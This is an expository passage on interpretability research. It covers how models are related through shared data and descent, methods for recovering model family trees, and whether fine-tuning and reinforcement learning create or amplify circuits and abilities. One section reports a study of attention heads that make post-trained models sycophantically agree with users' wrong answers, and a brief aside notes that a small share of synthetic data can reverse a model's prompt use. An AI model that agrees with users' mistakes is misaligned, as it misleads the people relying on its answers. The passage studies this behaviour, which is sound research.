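$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

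independent models when estimating an average. With seven models and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.75. The true correlation is unknown, but there are several reasons to think it is well above zero.

The most obvious reason separately trained models behave alike is that they learn from shared text. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested models from four developers on features of 300 writing systems and found that their errors were correlated. The paper attributes this to the web text they all learn from, but some of the correlation could come from facts that are hard for any model.

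Models that split words into tokens similarly could also fail in similar ways for reasons unrelated to their circuits. In a Southern Quechua version of Yang and colleagues' task, the tokenizer often merged the end of a noun with its suffix when words were spelled normally, and every model did worse than when each suffix was a separate token.

Shared training recipes are a third reason that separately trained models can resemble each other. In all 50 PolyPythias runs, the learning rate rose until about step 2,000 and then declined, and internal representations changed at a speed that roughly followed this schedule. The schedule may therefore have caused some of the phases these runs share.

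Synthetic data makes it harder to trace how models are related. Developers increasingly train on text written by other models. If 3% of synthetic documents can reverse how SmolLM2 uses its prompt, two models trained on text from the same generator could get the same circuit from that text rather than by converging on it independently.

Biologists have faced this problem for decades. If 40 species of duck have both webbed feet and flat bills, that isn't 40 separate cases of the two traits evolving together, because the ducks probably inherited both from one ancestor. The standard remedy is to expect related species to resemble each other in proportion to the history they share, and to count only the resemblance beyond that. Linguists have adopted these methods for language families, in several forms:

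- *Evolution and trade-off dynamics of functional load* (2021) first measures how closely a trait follows the family tree, with a statistic called Blomberg's K. It is 0 if the trait is scattered at random and 1 if it fits the tree as expected. Because the true tree is uncertain, the study repeats the analysis on 1,000 likely ones.
- *Phylogenetic typology* (2021) treats each whole lineage, and not each language, as one data point when it compares statistical models.
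- *Computational Typology* (2025) splits each correlation into a part between families and a part within them. For two features of word structure and word order, the correlation between families was clearly positive. Within families, the estimate was 0.50, but the plausible range ran from −0.67 to 0.98.

That last result is a reason for caution in comparing language models, because a pattern can be clear across families while the data barely constrain it within them, or the reverse. The 45 pairwise correlations that Liu and colleagues report all come from four model families, and a single average doesn't separate the pattern within families from the pattern across them.

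No published study appears to have applied such a correction to the circuits or training histories of language models. A simple version would add a term for each developer, as *Computational Typology* does for each language family, but the successful runs come from just four developers, so very little variation would remain for estimating other effects.

In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) think that comparative methods from evolutionary neuroscience would need substantial reformulation before they could apply to artificial networks. Comparisons between species are informative partly because evolution conserves so much along each lineage. The paper points out that artificial networks ordinarily have no true inheritance and no developmental constraints like those a genome imposes.

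Models that start from separate random weights do not descend from one another, though developers also fine-tune and distil existing models, which creates something much closer to descent. A separately trained model can take its web text from one source, its tokenizer from another and its synthetic exercises from a competitor's model, so researchers would need a table of what models share instead of a family tree. They could fill in most of that table today for open models such as Pythia and OLMo, but not for models whose developers keep their training data secret.

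## Comparing a model with the models derived from it

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, so the new model starts from the old model's weights instead of from random numbers. Head 3 of layer 21 in the new model is therefore the same head as in the old one, apart from whatever the extra training changed. Heads in two separately trained models don't correspond just because they share a layer and head number.

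Developers derive models from one another in several ways:

| Method | What the new model inherits | What the developer does next |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and post-training | All the weights | Trains on conversations, instructions or problems with checkable answers |
| Continued pretraining | All the weights | Trains on more text, general or specialist |
| Pruning | The weights that the developer does not delete | Often retrains briefly to repair the damage |
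| Distillation | The outputs of a "teacher" model | Trains a "student" to imitate them |

A distilled model can derive from two other models in different ways. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B started from the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and was trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. It could have inherited attention heads from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. DeepSeek-R1 supplied only examples of behaviour, so training had to build new circuits or adapt existing ones to imitate them, and the resulting circuits need not resemble those in DeepSeek-R1.

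### What a shared circuit shows about dates

If a base model and its fine-tuned descendants share a circuit, the simplest explanation is that the circuit formed before they split. Biologists use the same reasoning to infer what an extinct ancestor was like. Language model researchers can often skip the inference because they can still download and test the ancestor.

The comparison then amounts to a study with two checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from the end of post-training. If a circuit is found in both, its onset bracket covers all of pretraining, which may be trillions of tokens. That is very wide, but it shows that post-training did not create the circuit, which is often what people want to know.

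When a developer has not released the base model, researchers can only examine the models derived from it. If two models fine-tuned from the same base share a circuit, they probably inherited it, but each could have acquired it during fine-tuning. This is quite likely if both were trained on the same instructions or to imitate the same teacher model. A merged model, which combines the weights of two parents, could have inherited the circuit from either. If a circuit is present in a model that was pruned without retraining, its weights were in the parent, but a missing circuit may have been removed by the pruning.

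Some difficulties remain even when the base model is available. A head can stay in the same place but change its function, as Yin and Steinhardt suspect many induction heads did, so the researcher has to test the function in both the base model and the derived one. If a circuit seems to be missing from the base model, it may be present but inactive, or the test may not suit a model that wasn't trained on conversations.

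### Recovering a lost family tree

All of this assumes the researcher knows which model descends from which. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, found that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, lacked this information. They developed a way to recover it from the weights alone.

Their method first looks for close relatives. Fine-tuning moves the weights only a little, so a parent and child should lie close together. For models $u$ and $v$ with $L$ layers, the distance is

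$$\ell(u,v) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \lVert u_l - v_l \rVert$$

In a family of 21 image models, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of steps between two models on the true family tree. But it is the same in both directions, so it can't show which of the two came first. For that, Horwitz and colleagues use kurtosis, a measure of how far a set of numbers is dominated by outliers:

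$$k(u) = \sum_{l} \frac{E[(u_l-\mu)^4]}{\left(E[(u_l-\mu)^2]\right)^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the average weight in the layer. Ten weights of which half are 1 and half are −1 have a kurtosis of 1. Eight zeros, a 1 and a −1 have a kurtosis of 5. In the models they examined, kurtosis rose almost steadily during general training and fell almost steadily during specialised training. If two close relatives are both specialised models, the one with the higher kurtosis is therefore probably the parent. An algorithm then picks the tree that best fits the distances and directions.

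On 105 fully fine-tuned image models from five unrelated ancestors, the method got 94% of the links right, including their direction. Pruning 90% of the models' weights lowered the method's accuracy by only 4%. For five public versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, it recovered every link but one: it identified version 1.4 as a child of version 1.3, when the two are siblings.

The main weakness is that the user has to know which of the two kinds of training each model went through, because kurtosis moves in opposite directions in them. A mistake can swap parent and child in a link. This matters little for a circuit that both models have, but it makes a gain look like a loss when only one has the circuit. The method also assumes a single parent, so it does not fully handle merged models.

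Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, tried to recover family trees from outputs, which makes it possible to include models whose weights are secret. They borrowed a formula from population genetics, with prompts in the role of genes and continuations in the role of gene variants. If $P_1(a \mid g)$ is the probability that the first model continues prompt $g$ with $a$, the similarity of two models is

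$$S = \frac{\sum_g \sum_a P_1(a \mid g)\,P_2(a \mid g)}{\sqrt{\sum_g \sum_a P_1(a \mid g)^2 \; \sum_g \sum_a P_2(a \mid g)^2}}$$

$S$ is 1 if the models agree on the probability of every continuation, and 0 if they never continue a prompt in the same way. Yax and colleagues found that 128 prompts with 32 samples each were enough. They compared only the first four characters of each continuation because models split words into tokens differently.

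With mathematical prompts, the method correctly reconstructed the relations among five descendants of Mistral 7B. With code prompts, it got the branches right but misplaced the root. Across 111 open and 45 closed models, models from most developers formed clear clusters. But OPT, Pythia and one Falcon model were mixed together, although none descends from another. Yax and colleagues attribute the mixing to training text, since each model learned from its own version of Common Crawl, a huge copy of the public web.

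Similar outputs are therefore poor evidence that two models inherited a circuit. Fine-tuning can also change a model's answers a great deal while leaving its circuits much the same, so different outputs don't show that a circuit was lost. A correct family tree shows where the models split, but researchers still have to look for the circuit in each one.

### Tracking what is in the box

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, compared a circuit across Llama-7B and three models derived from it. The task is to recall which object is in which box. A prompt might state that the key is in Box M, the lamp is in Box T, and so on for seven boxes, then end with "Box T contains the" for the model to complete. Llama-7B was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing randomly among the seven objects.

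They identified 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that could do the task without help from the other heads. Then they tested the same 72 heads in each descendant, replacing the output of all other heads with its average:

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy with Llama-7B's 72 heads | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | (base model) | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | Users' conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
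| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with most weights frozen | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random sets of 72 heads scored 1% or less. Three models are very unlikely to have developed new circuits in the same heads that Llama-7B uses, so the circuit almost certainly dates from before the split.

The position heads and the copying heads also kept their roles in all three descendants. The position heads pass along the position of the right object in the list, and the copying heads, which come last, attend to that position and copy the object there. When the researchers took the position heads' output from a prompt whose answer was third in the list and patched it into another prompt, the model tended to name the third object in that prompt's list.

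To find out what fine-tuning on arithmetic improved, Prakash and colleagues patched between models. They ran Llama-7B and a descendant on the same prompt and inserted the descendant's head outputs into Llama-7B. Inserting the output of the copying heads raised Llama-7B to the descendant's accuracy, but that output contains the object, so the patch largely supplies the answer. Inserting the output of the heads that pass on the position also improved accuracy substantially. This is better evidence, because Llama-7B still had to retrieve the object itself.

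New circuit searches in the two arithmetic models each found 175 heads, including most of the original 72. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning added heads to the circuit. That may be right, but their search considered only a chosen number of candidates and discarded heads that contributed less than 1%. Some of the extra heads could have been doing the same job in Llama-7B too weakly to be included. Testing those heads in Llama-7B would date them separately from the original circuit.

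The improvement also complicates the question of what the circuit was first for. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B got better at the box task by training on arithmetic, so locating objects in boxes was not what lowered the loss while these heads improved.

### Heads that carry a user's opinion

Post-trained models often agree with a user who is wrong. Post-training may be a cause, since it rewards answers that people like. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads responsible and then checked whether the base model had them.

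Chen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers correctly when asked plainly but gets wrong when the user states a wrong opinion. Suppose the right answer is D and the user believes it is B. A head that helps change the model's answer from D to B might carry the user's opinion, or it might fetch whichever answer the model chooses. To distinguish these, they made a third version of each question that states no opinion but swaps the labels of the two options, so the model should again change from D to B, this time correctly.

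For each head, they patched its output from the plain prompt into the altered one and measured how far the original answer recovered:

$$\bar{\Delta} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{altered}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{altered}}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is D's lead over B. Suppose D leads by 4 on the plain prompt and trails by 2 when the user favours B. If patching one head reduces the deficit to 1.4, that head scores 0.1.

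Heads in layer 17 and later had an effect in both altered versions, so they retrieve answers of any kind. Some earlier heads had an effect only when there was an opinion. Patching the four strongest of these together cut the rate of agreement with the wrong opinion from 100% to 13.5%. These early heads are not induction heads, and they still carried the opinion when the user described the answer without using any of its words.

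Chen and colleagues then repeated the measurements in Llama-3.1-8B, the base model:

| | Early heads (opinion) | Late heads (answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten heads shared by base and post-trained model | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation of effects across heads | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Slope of post-trained effect against base effect | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| Average effect of the post-trained model's top ten, in the base model | 0.051 | 0.117 |
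| Average effect of the same ten, in the post-trained model | 0.116 | 0.118 |

Post-training barely changed the answer heads. Most of the opinion heads also existed before post-training, but post-training amplified them. The estimated amplification depends on the measure. The last two rows suggest that the effect more than doubled, but they cover heads chosen for being strong *after* post-training, which exaggerates growth. The slope understates growth, because noise in the base model's scores flattens it. Dividing the slope by the correlation (1.33 / 0.68 = 1.96) implies that effects were about twice as spread out in the post-trained model, so a rough doubling seems plausible.

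A base model has no convention that "I" in a prompt means a user, so Chen and colleagues reworded the prompts for both models to state the wrong answer as a bare fact ("The answer is (B)."). The post-trained model still received this statement inside the usual chat format, which could account for some of the amplification. But the prompts for the late heads also differed in format, and those heads' effects barely changed. The comparison also covers only one of the study's three post-trained models.

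The wording suggests what these heads may have been for. If ordinary text states that the answer is B, it will probably give B again later. A head that carries the assertion forward would lower the loss on such text, even though there is no user to please. If that was the original function, post-training strengthened an existing mechanism for keeping text consistent. It may have done so because agreement earned approval, or because a good assistant has to pay attention to what users tell it, in which case agreement with their mistakes is a side effect. Measuring the heads before and after post-training can't distinguish these two explanations. Ahmad and colleagues faced a similar problem when they found that base models already had the opposition that makes self-repair look like a backup mechanism.

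One might hope to settle such questions by subtracting the base model from its descendant. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, show that an exact subtraction is always possible. At each layer $l$, feed the fine-tuned model's current activations $x$ to the base model's version of the layer as well:

$$f_{\text{tuned}}(x, l) = \underbrace{f_{\text{base}}(x, l)}_{\text{pretraining}} + \underbrace{f_{\text{tuned}}(x, l) - f_{\text{base}}(x, l)}_{\text{fine-tuning}}$$

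This splits the layer's output into a base part and a fine-tuning part, but doesn't show when the mechanism formed. If the base layer would add 2 to some activation and the tuned layer adds 5, the fine-tuning part is 3, whether fine-tuning built something new or amplified a head that already existed. For the opinion heads, much of an old mechanism's effect would be attributed to fine-tuning.

### Does reinforcement learning create reasoning?

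The best-known argument about what post-training adds concerns reasoning. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Models trained this way write long solutions in which they check their work and abandon bad approaches. At first, researchers described these habits as emerging during reinforcement learning.

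Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether the base models could already solve the same problems. Their measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$ on each attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

An invented example with two problems shows why $k$ matters:

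| | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model does much better than the base model with one attempt but much worse with 256. Yue and colleagues found a less extreme version of this pattern in real models. The trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 did better at small $k$, but the base models overtook them as $k$ rose to the tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more at $k = 128$. During one training run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

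A model might guess its way to a right answer with enough attempts, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems. In a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had solved 25 that it usually got wrong, and 24 of these had at least one solution with valid reasoning. For two problems, the researchers also checked how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, and found that they were among its more likely outputs. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every $k$, which suggests that it learned something new from its teacher.

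For the mathematical tasks, this is strong evidence that much of the ability existed before reinforcement learning. The programming and image results date the ability less well, because the comparison model in those tests had already been through other post-training. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model given much longer reinforcement learning would overtake the base model.

Later work has mostly supported the first claim and qualified the second. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model had been tested only on its most probable answer. When allowed to sample 64 answers, it solved all 29 problems, and it was right on 23.5% of single attempts, so most of the problems were already within its ability. Short training mainly taught the model to format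 its answers, while longer training also modestly improved its reasoning. The study also identified a small group of features that the trained model needed for arithmetic, but injecting them into the base model recovered only a little of the gain.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that fixing just the first two tokens of a base model's response could bring it close to its counterpart trained with reinforcement learning, with far fewer than 64 attempts. Another short cue made a base model refuse requests more selectively, as its post-trained versions do. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that base models can already backtrack and verify, and that training mainly teaches them when to do so.

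The argument that reinforcement learning can create new capabilities starts from a weakness in the usual method. If every attempt at a problem fails, there is nothing to reward, so the model learns nothing from the problems it can't yet solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses this to explain why ordinary reinforcement learning seems to stay within the base model's limits, and argues that a suitable sequence of problems can get past them. The paper also gives a fair test, which checks whether the trained model solves problems that the base model fails to solve in the same large number of attempts.

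### Elicitation and creation

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, proposed definitions for the two sides of this dispute. A model's *accessible support* is the set of behaviours it can produce in practice with a limited budget of sampling, search and training. *Elicitation* makes behaviours within that set more reliable, and *creation* changes the set. The budget has to be limited because a language model gives almost every string of tokens some tiny probability, so without a limit almost any proof would count as something the base model could already do.

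They start from the usual form of reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses but penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. If $p_0(y \mid x)$ is the base model's probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $R$ is the reward, the ideal result is

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies the old probabilities, so it can have dramatic effects without adding anything. Suppose the base model uses a wrong method 50% of the time and a right one 1% of the time, and only the right one earns a reward of 1. With $\beta = 0.2$, training multiplies the odds of the right method by $e^5$, or about 148, and it becomes three times as common as the wrong one. Anyone who looked at single answers would think the model had learned a new method.

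Li and Liu distinguish four situations:

| Situation | In the base model | What post-training does |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by demonstrations | The behaviour is common | Stabilises it |
| In the tail | Rare, but appears in repeated sampling | Makes it common |
| Behind a barrier | Needs a run of improbable steps | Has to change how the model searches |
| Unsupported | Absent | Needs new information or tools |

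In the third case, training begins to create capabilities. If a proof has ten steps and the model gets each one right one time in ten, it would need about ten billion attempts to produce the whole proof by chance. If a checker confirms each step and the model continues from the last correct one, it needs about a hundred attempts at single steps. Li and Liu therefore credit the checker and the search as much as the reward. Similarly, they argue that supervised training creates a capability if its examples come from a stronger model.

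The definitions are useful, but the boundary they draw is not fixed. Whether a behaviour was accessible depends on the number of attempts allowed, just as an onset date depends on the threshold, and Li and Liu say they are not offering a unique way to measure it. The boundary can also move during training. If training on easy problems makes the first five steps of that proof reliable, the full proof needs about 100,000 attempts instead of ten billion. Each round of training has only reweighted what the model could already do, but the combined effect looks like creation. This may be how a curriculum or sustained training adds something that short training doesn't.

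The definitions also concern behaviour, not circuits. On their own, Llama-7B's 72 heads recover less than half of Goat-7B's improvement at boxes (7 of 16 percentage points), and the rest depends on other heads. A gain in reasoning could likewise come from heads that the base model already used for reasoning, from other heads, or from both. Pass@k can therefore show that an ability predates reinforcement learning, but not that the trained model still produces it by the same mechanism. To show that, someone would have to study reasoning the way Prakash and colleagues studied boxes.

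### What "base model" means

A base model continues text, so it can fail a test written for an assistant even when it has the skill. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether base models could fix bugs in real software, which involves running commands, reading the results and editing files. They presented the task as a log for the model to continue, and began each log with a few steps taken by a post-trained model. One base model fixed 37.7% of the bugs in a standard test on the first attempt. Scores depended heavily on the set-up. Another base model, with the same weights, scored 21.85% with one set of tools and 32.95% with a second.

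Giving a base model more help in a test makes a researcher more likely to find an ability, but it also makes it more likely that the help supplied part of that ability. The opening steps in Qin and colleagues' logs didn't contain the solution, but they could have guided the model toward it. Two fixed tokens supply very little information, so success with them is better evidence that the base model already had the skill but wasn't using it.

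Even with a perfect test, the term "base model" can mislead. Developers now often put instructions and worked solutions into the later stages of pretraining, though people tend to think of a base model as trained only on ordinary text. Qin and colleagues describe a 30-billion-weight model of their own whose second stage of pretraining included questions, answers and instructions, and whose third added records of agents at work. During the third stage, its success rate at fixing bugs rose from 10.15% to 27.3%. A study that compared only the finished base model with its post-trained version would correctly date much of this skill to before post-training, but it would be wrong to conclude that the skill came from ordinary text.

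The same doubt applies to the two-token cues. If a base model was trained on thousands of solutions that begin the same way, those tokens may elicit a style of reasoning it learned from them. If earlier reasoning models wrote those solutions, the reinforcement learning that first produced the style happened in a different model.

This practice may well spread. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models from scratch and found that even those with eight billion weights were unreliable on very simple two-step questions after a trillion tokens. One such question gives some people's birth years, states that other people were born in the same year as one of them, and asks when one of those others was born. Allen-Zhu warns that a skill missing at the end of pretraining can be hard to add later, and advises developers to include reasoning examples from an early stage. As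 more developers do so, comparing a base model with its descendants will reveal less about where an ability came from. Checkpoints from within pretraining and a record of what each stage contained would help. Qin and colleagues had both, but still could not fully explain their model's jump, because the stage that introduced the agent records also quadrupled the length of text the model trained on.

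## Experiments that change training to test what a circuit depended on

To find out whether agent records or longer texts caused the jump in Qin and colleagues' model, someone would have to train it again with only one of the two changes. Comparing checkpoints, or models from different runs, cannot replace that experiment. Suppose structure A appears before ability B in every model anyone has examined. A may have made B possible, both may depend on some third development, or A may just be easier to learn. All three explanations fit the same checkpoints, but they lead to different predictions about a model that never develops A.

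Ablating A in the finished model can't show whether the network had to learn A. As Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity considered harmful*, ablation removes a part from a network that trained with that part in place.

A training intervention prevents, delays or hastens A, so that the researcher can see what happens to B. There are several places to intervene:

| What changes | How | Example |
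|---|---|---|
| The loss | Penalise or reward a structure, or leave some tokens out of the loss | Discourage heads from attending to grammatically related words |
| The data | Add, remove, reweight or reorder text | Insert strings of repeated random tokens |
| The weights | Reset, freeze or transplant part of the network | Singh and colleagues' small networks trained with a finished second layer |
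| A component's activity | Hold it at a chosen value while the rest of the network learns, which researchers call clamping | Supply one half of an induction circuit and see how fast the other half forms |

### Heads that follow grammar

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) studied BERT, a model that learns to fill in blanked-out words using the words on both sides. Some of BERT's attention heads each specialise in one syntactic relation, such as the link between a verb and its subject or between a verb and its object. In "The clerk who signed the leases resigned", a head that links verbs to their subjects would link "resigned" to "clerk", although "leases" is nearer. Chen and colleagues call this specialisation syntactic attention structure.

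Two 2019 studies of trained models suggested that the structure matters. Clark and co-workers found that the attention of specialised heads matches the grammatical links in a sentence. Voita and co-workers found that removing those heads did more damage than removing others. Neither result shows that BERT needed the heads to learn grammar.

Chen and colleagues measured the structure by picking the best head for each grammatical relation and counting how often it linked a word to the right partner. They measured grammatical ability with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". A pair counts as correct when the model assigns a higher probability to the acceptable sentence.

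*The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* first compared 25 finished BERT models that differed only in their random seeds. The structure score did not correlate significantly with grammatical ability or with the loss on blanked-out words. The paper suggests that the seeds may not have varied the structure enough to affect behaviour. If all 25 models had enough of the structure, the remaining differences would hardly matter.

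Training histories were more informative. In three new runs, the structure score shot up about 20,000 steps into training, just as the loss began to fall steeply. The structure score then levelled off, and grammatical ability began its own abrupt rise before the loss flattened out at around step 30,000. Chen and colleagues dated each onset to the step $t$ where the curve $f$ bends most sharply upwards:

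$$\arg\max_t \; [f(t+\Delta) - f(t)] - [f(t) - f(t-\Delta)]$$

Both jumps also appeared in continuous measures, so all-or-nothing scoring had not created them. Nor did the learning rate change abruptly at that point.

The order was suggestive, so they intervened. They added a term to the loss for every pair of grammatically linked words:

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

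Here $\gamma$ is the strongest attention that any head pays from one word of the pair to the other, added up over the two directions. A positive $\lambda$ penalises the structure and a negative $\lambda$ rewards it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

| Training | Loss on blanked-out words | Grammatical ability | Score on other language tasks after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
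| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Structure promoted | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Structure suppressed | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

When the structure was suppressed throughout training, neither jump clearly occurred, and grammatical ability ended lower. The promoted models are evidence that the penalty hadn't just made the suppressed models worse at everything, because they had even higher loss but matched ordinary models in grammatical ability. Promoting the structure also made both jumps come earlier, in the same order. This is perhaps the best evidence that the two jumps are related, since unrelated jumps would not be expected to shift together.

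Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability. That is a little strong, because the suppressed models kept about 70% of the ordinary models' advantage over guessing, which would score 0.50. They also acknowledge that models eventually develop other ways to represent some of what the structure supplies. A safer conclusion is that BERT's sudden improvement in grammar depended on the structure, or on something closely tied to it.

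Grammatically linked words are often neighbours, so the penalty may have weakened attention to nearby words in general, not only to grammatically linked ones. In the suppressed models, attention depended less on distance, and the nearest words no longer received most of it. Training another set of models with a penalty on attention to equally close but grammatically unrelated words would help to separate the two effects.

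Surprisingly, as the last row of the table shows, suppressing the structure for 3,000 steps and then allowing it led to a faster and larger jump in the structure and a slightly lower loss. This advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Chen and colleagues argue that the structure competes with another useful strategy, which seems to draw on words further away. The suppressed models began to use this other strategy at around step 6,000. When the researchers kept suppressing the structure past that step, it never made its usual jump, even after they stopped.

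### Neurons that respond to one class

Saphra's standard example, the neurons in image classifiers that respond mainly to one class, also comes from a training intervention. Leavitt and Morcos gave each neuron a selectivity score:

$$\text{SI} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activity on its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average on all the others. A neuron that averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else scores 0.5. They then added the network's average score to the loss as a penalty.

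In one network, penalising selectivity cut its average from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Cutting selectivity to about a third of its usual level left accuracy the same as without the penalty. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy, to about 25% at the strongest setting. The researchers also checked whether the selectivity in the penalised networks had moved into combinations of neurons, and found less of it there too. They ran each setting with 20 seeds, far more than most experiments of this kind use.

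To study why networks develop class-selective neurons, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed a larger network, ResNet-50, over 90 passes through its training images. Selectivity in the early and middle layers rose sharply during the first pass and fell over the next few. Ablating the most selective neurons did more damage during this early period than later. A strong penalty on selectivity from the start of training kept accuracy well below normal, but the same penalty made almost no difference when it began after one or five passes.

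Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective neurons in a trained network are left over from something it needed early in training. If so, they are not just a side effect. This conclusion also fits the earlier study, since a mild penalty from the start of training did little harm to ResNet-50.

The conclusion is likely but not certain. Rewarding selectivity during the first few passes also harmed learning, and both rewarding and penalizing it made the network predict too narrow a range of classes for a while. Any strong interference at the start of training may be harmful. The early ablations are weaker evidence than they seem, because ablating random neurons in the same layers did more damage than ablating selective ones at every stage. When the researchers lifted the penalty after the first few passes, the network slowly recovered over 20 or more further passes, so early selectivity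 seems to speed up learning more than it makes learning possible.

### Removing the reward for copying

Şahin and colleagues wanted to know whether language models need induction heads before they can learn other tasks from examples. They first added a training penalty on prefix matching. When they measured the penalty on random strings, the models did not show the pattern on those strings but still copied in natural text. When they measured it on the training text, prefix matching fell but copying survived, because the heads read the same information from a neighbouring position. They also reset the weights of any head whose prefix-matching score passed 0.3. A small model trained this way had about three times as many high-scoring heads as usual by the end.

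As long as copying lowered the loss, training produced some way to copy. So the researchers changed what the loss rewards. Their method, HAPAX, takes its name from *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text. It leaves position $j$ out of the loss if the pair of tokens ending there has occurred before:

$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } 1 < i < j \,\}$$

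$$L_{\text{HAPAX}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{U}|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{U}} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ contains all the positions outside $\mathcal{M}$. If a document mentions "Ilse Brandvold" twice, the model still reads the second "Brandvold", but predicting it earns nothing.

HAPAX penalizes induction as well as removing the reward for it. Among the tokens that still count, copying whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token is always wrong. For example, if "Ilse Tamm" appears later in the same document, "Tamm" counts, and a model that copies "Brandvold" at that point does badly.

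Şahin and colleagues trained an ordinary model and a HAPAX model, each with a billion weights and Pythia's design, on 41.7 billion tokens. The rule left out 31.7% of them. Losing that much training signal might have harmed copying whichever tokens went missing, so a third model skipped the same number of positions at random for the first 5,000 steps:

| At step 5,000 | Accuracy on repeated random tokens | Loss on held-out text |
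|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Random positions left out | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| HAPAX | 13.3% | 3.76 |

The choice of tokens, not their number, suppressed copying. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy on this test was 66% below the ordinary model's. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, most of them suddenly. Only one head did so in the HAPAX model, and it took about 1,800 steps.

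This experiment gives unusually direct evidence about a circuit's original function. If induction heads form because completing repeated pairs lowers the loss, removing that part of the loss should prevent most of them from forming, and it did. However, the experiment also penalised copying, which makes the evidence less clean. A variant could avoid this by leaving out of the loss every position whose preceding token has occurred before, whether copying would be right or wrong there.

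### Learning from examples with less copying

The main test used 34 tasks in which the model has to produce an answer instead of picking it out of the prompt, such as naming Egypt's capital after examples about Greece and China. Each prompt had five examples. In some tasks the right answer can still turn up by accident, because another example happens to share it. Şahin and colleagues therefore ran a second version that excluded the right answer from the examples:

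| Tasks | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter and spelling rules (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Facts (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Classifying passages (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

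On the standard version, the two models performed almost equally well overall. When the answer was excluded from the prompt, the HAPAX model did better overall. The models differed significantly on 28 tasks in this version, and the HAPAX model was better on 26 of them. Part of the ordinary model's success on the standard version had evidently come from repeating answers that appeared in the prompt.

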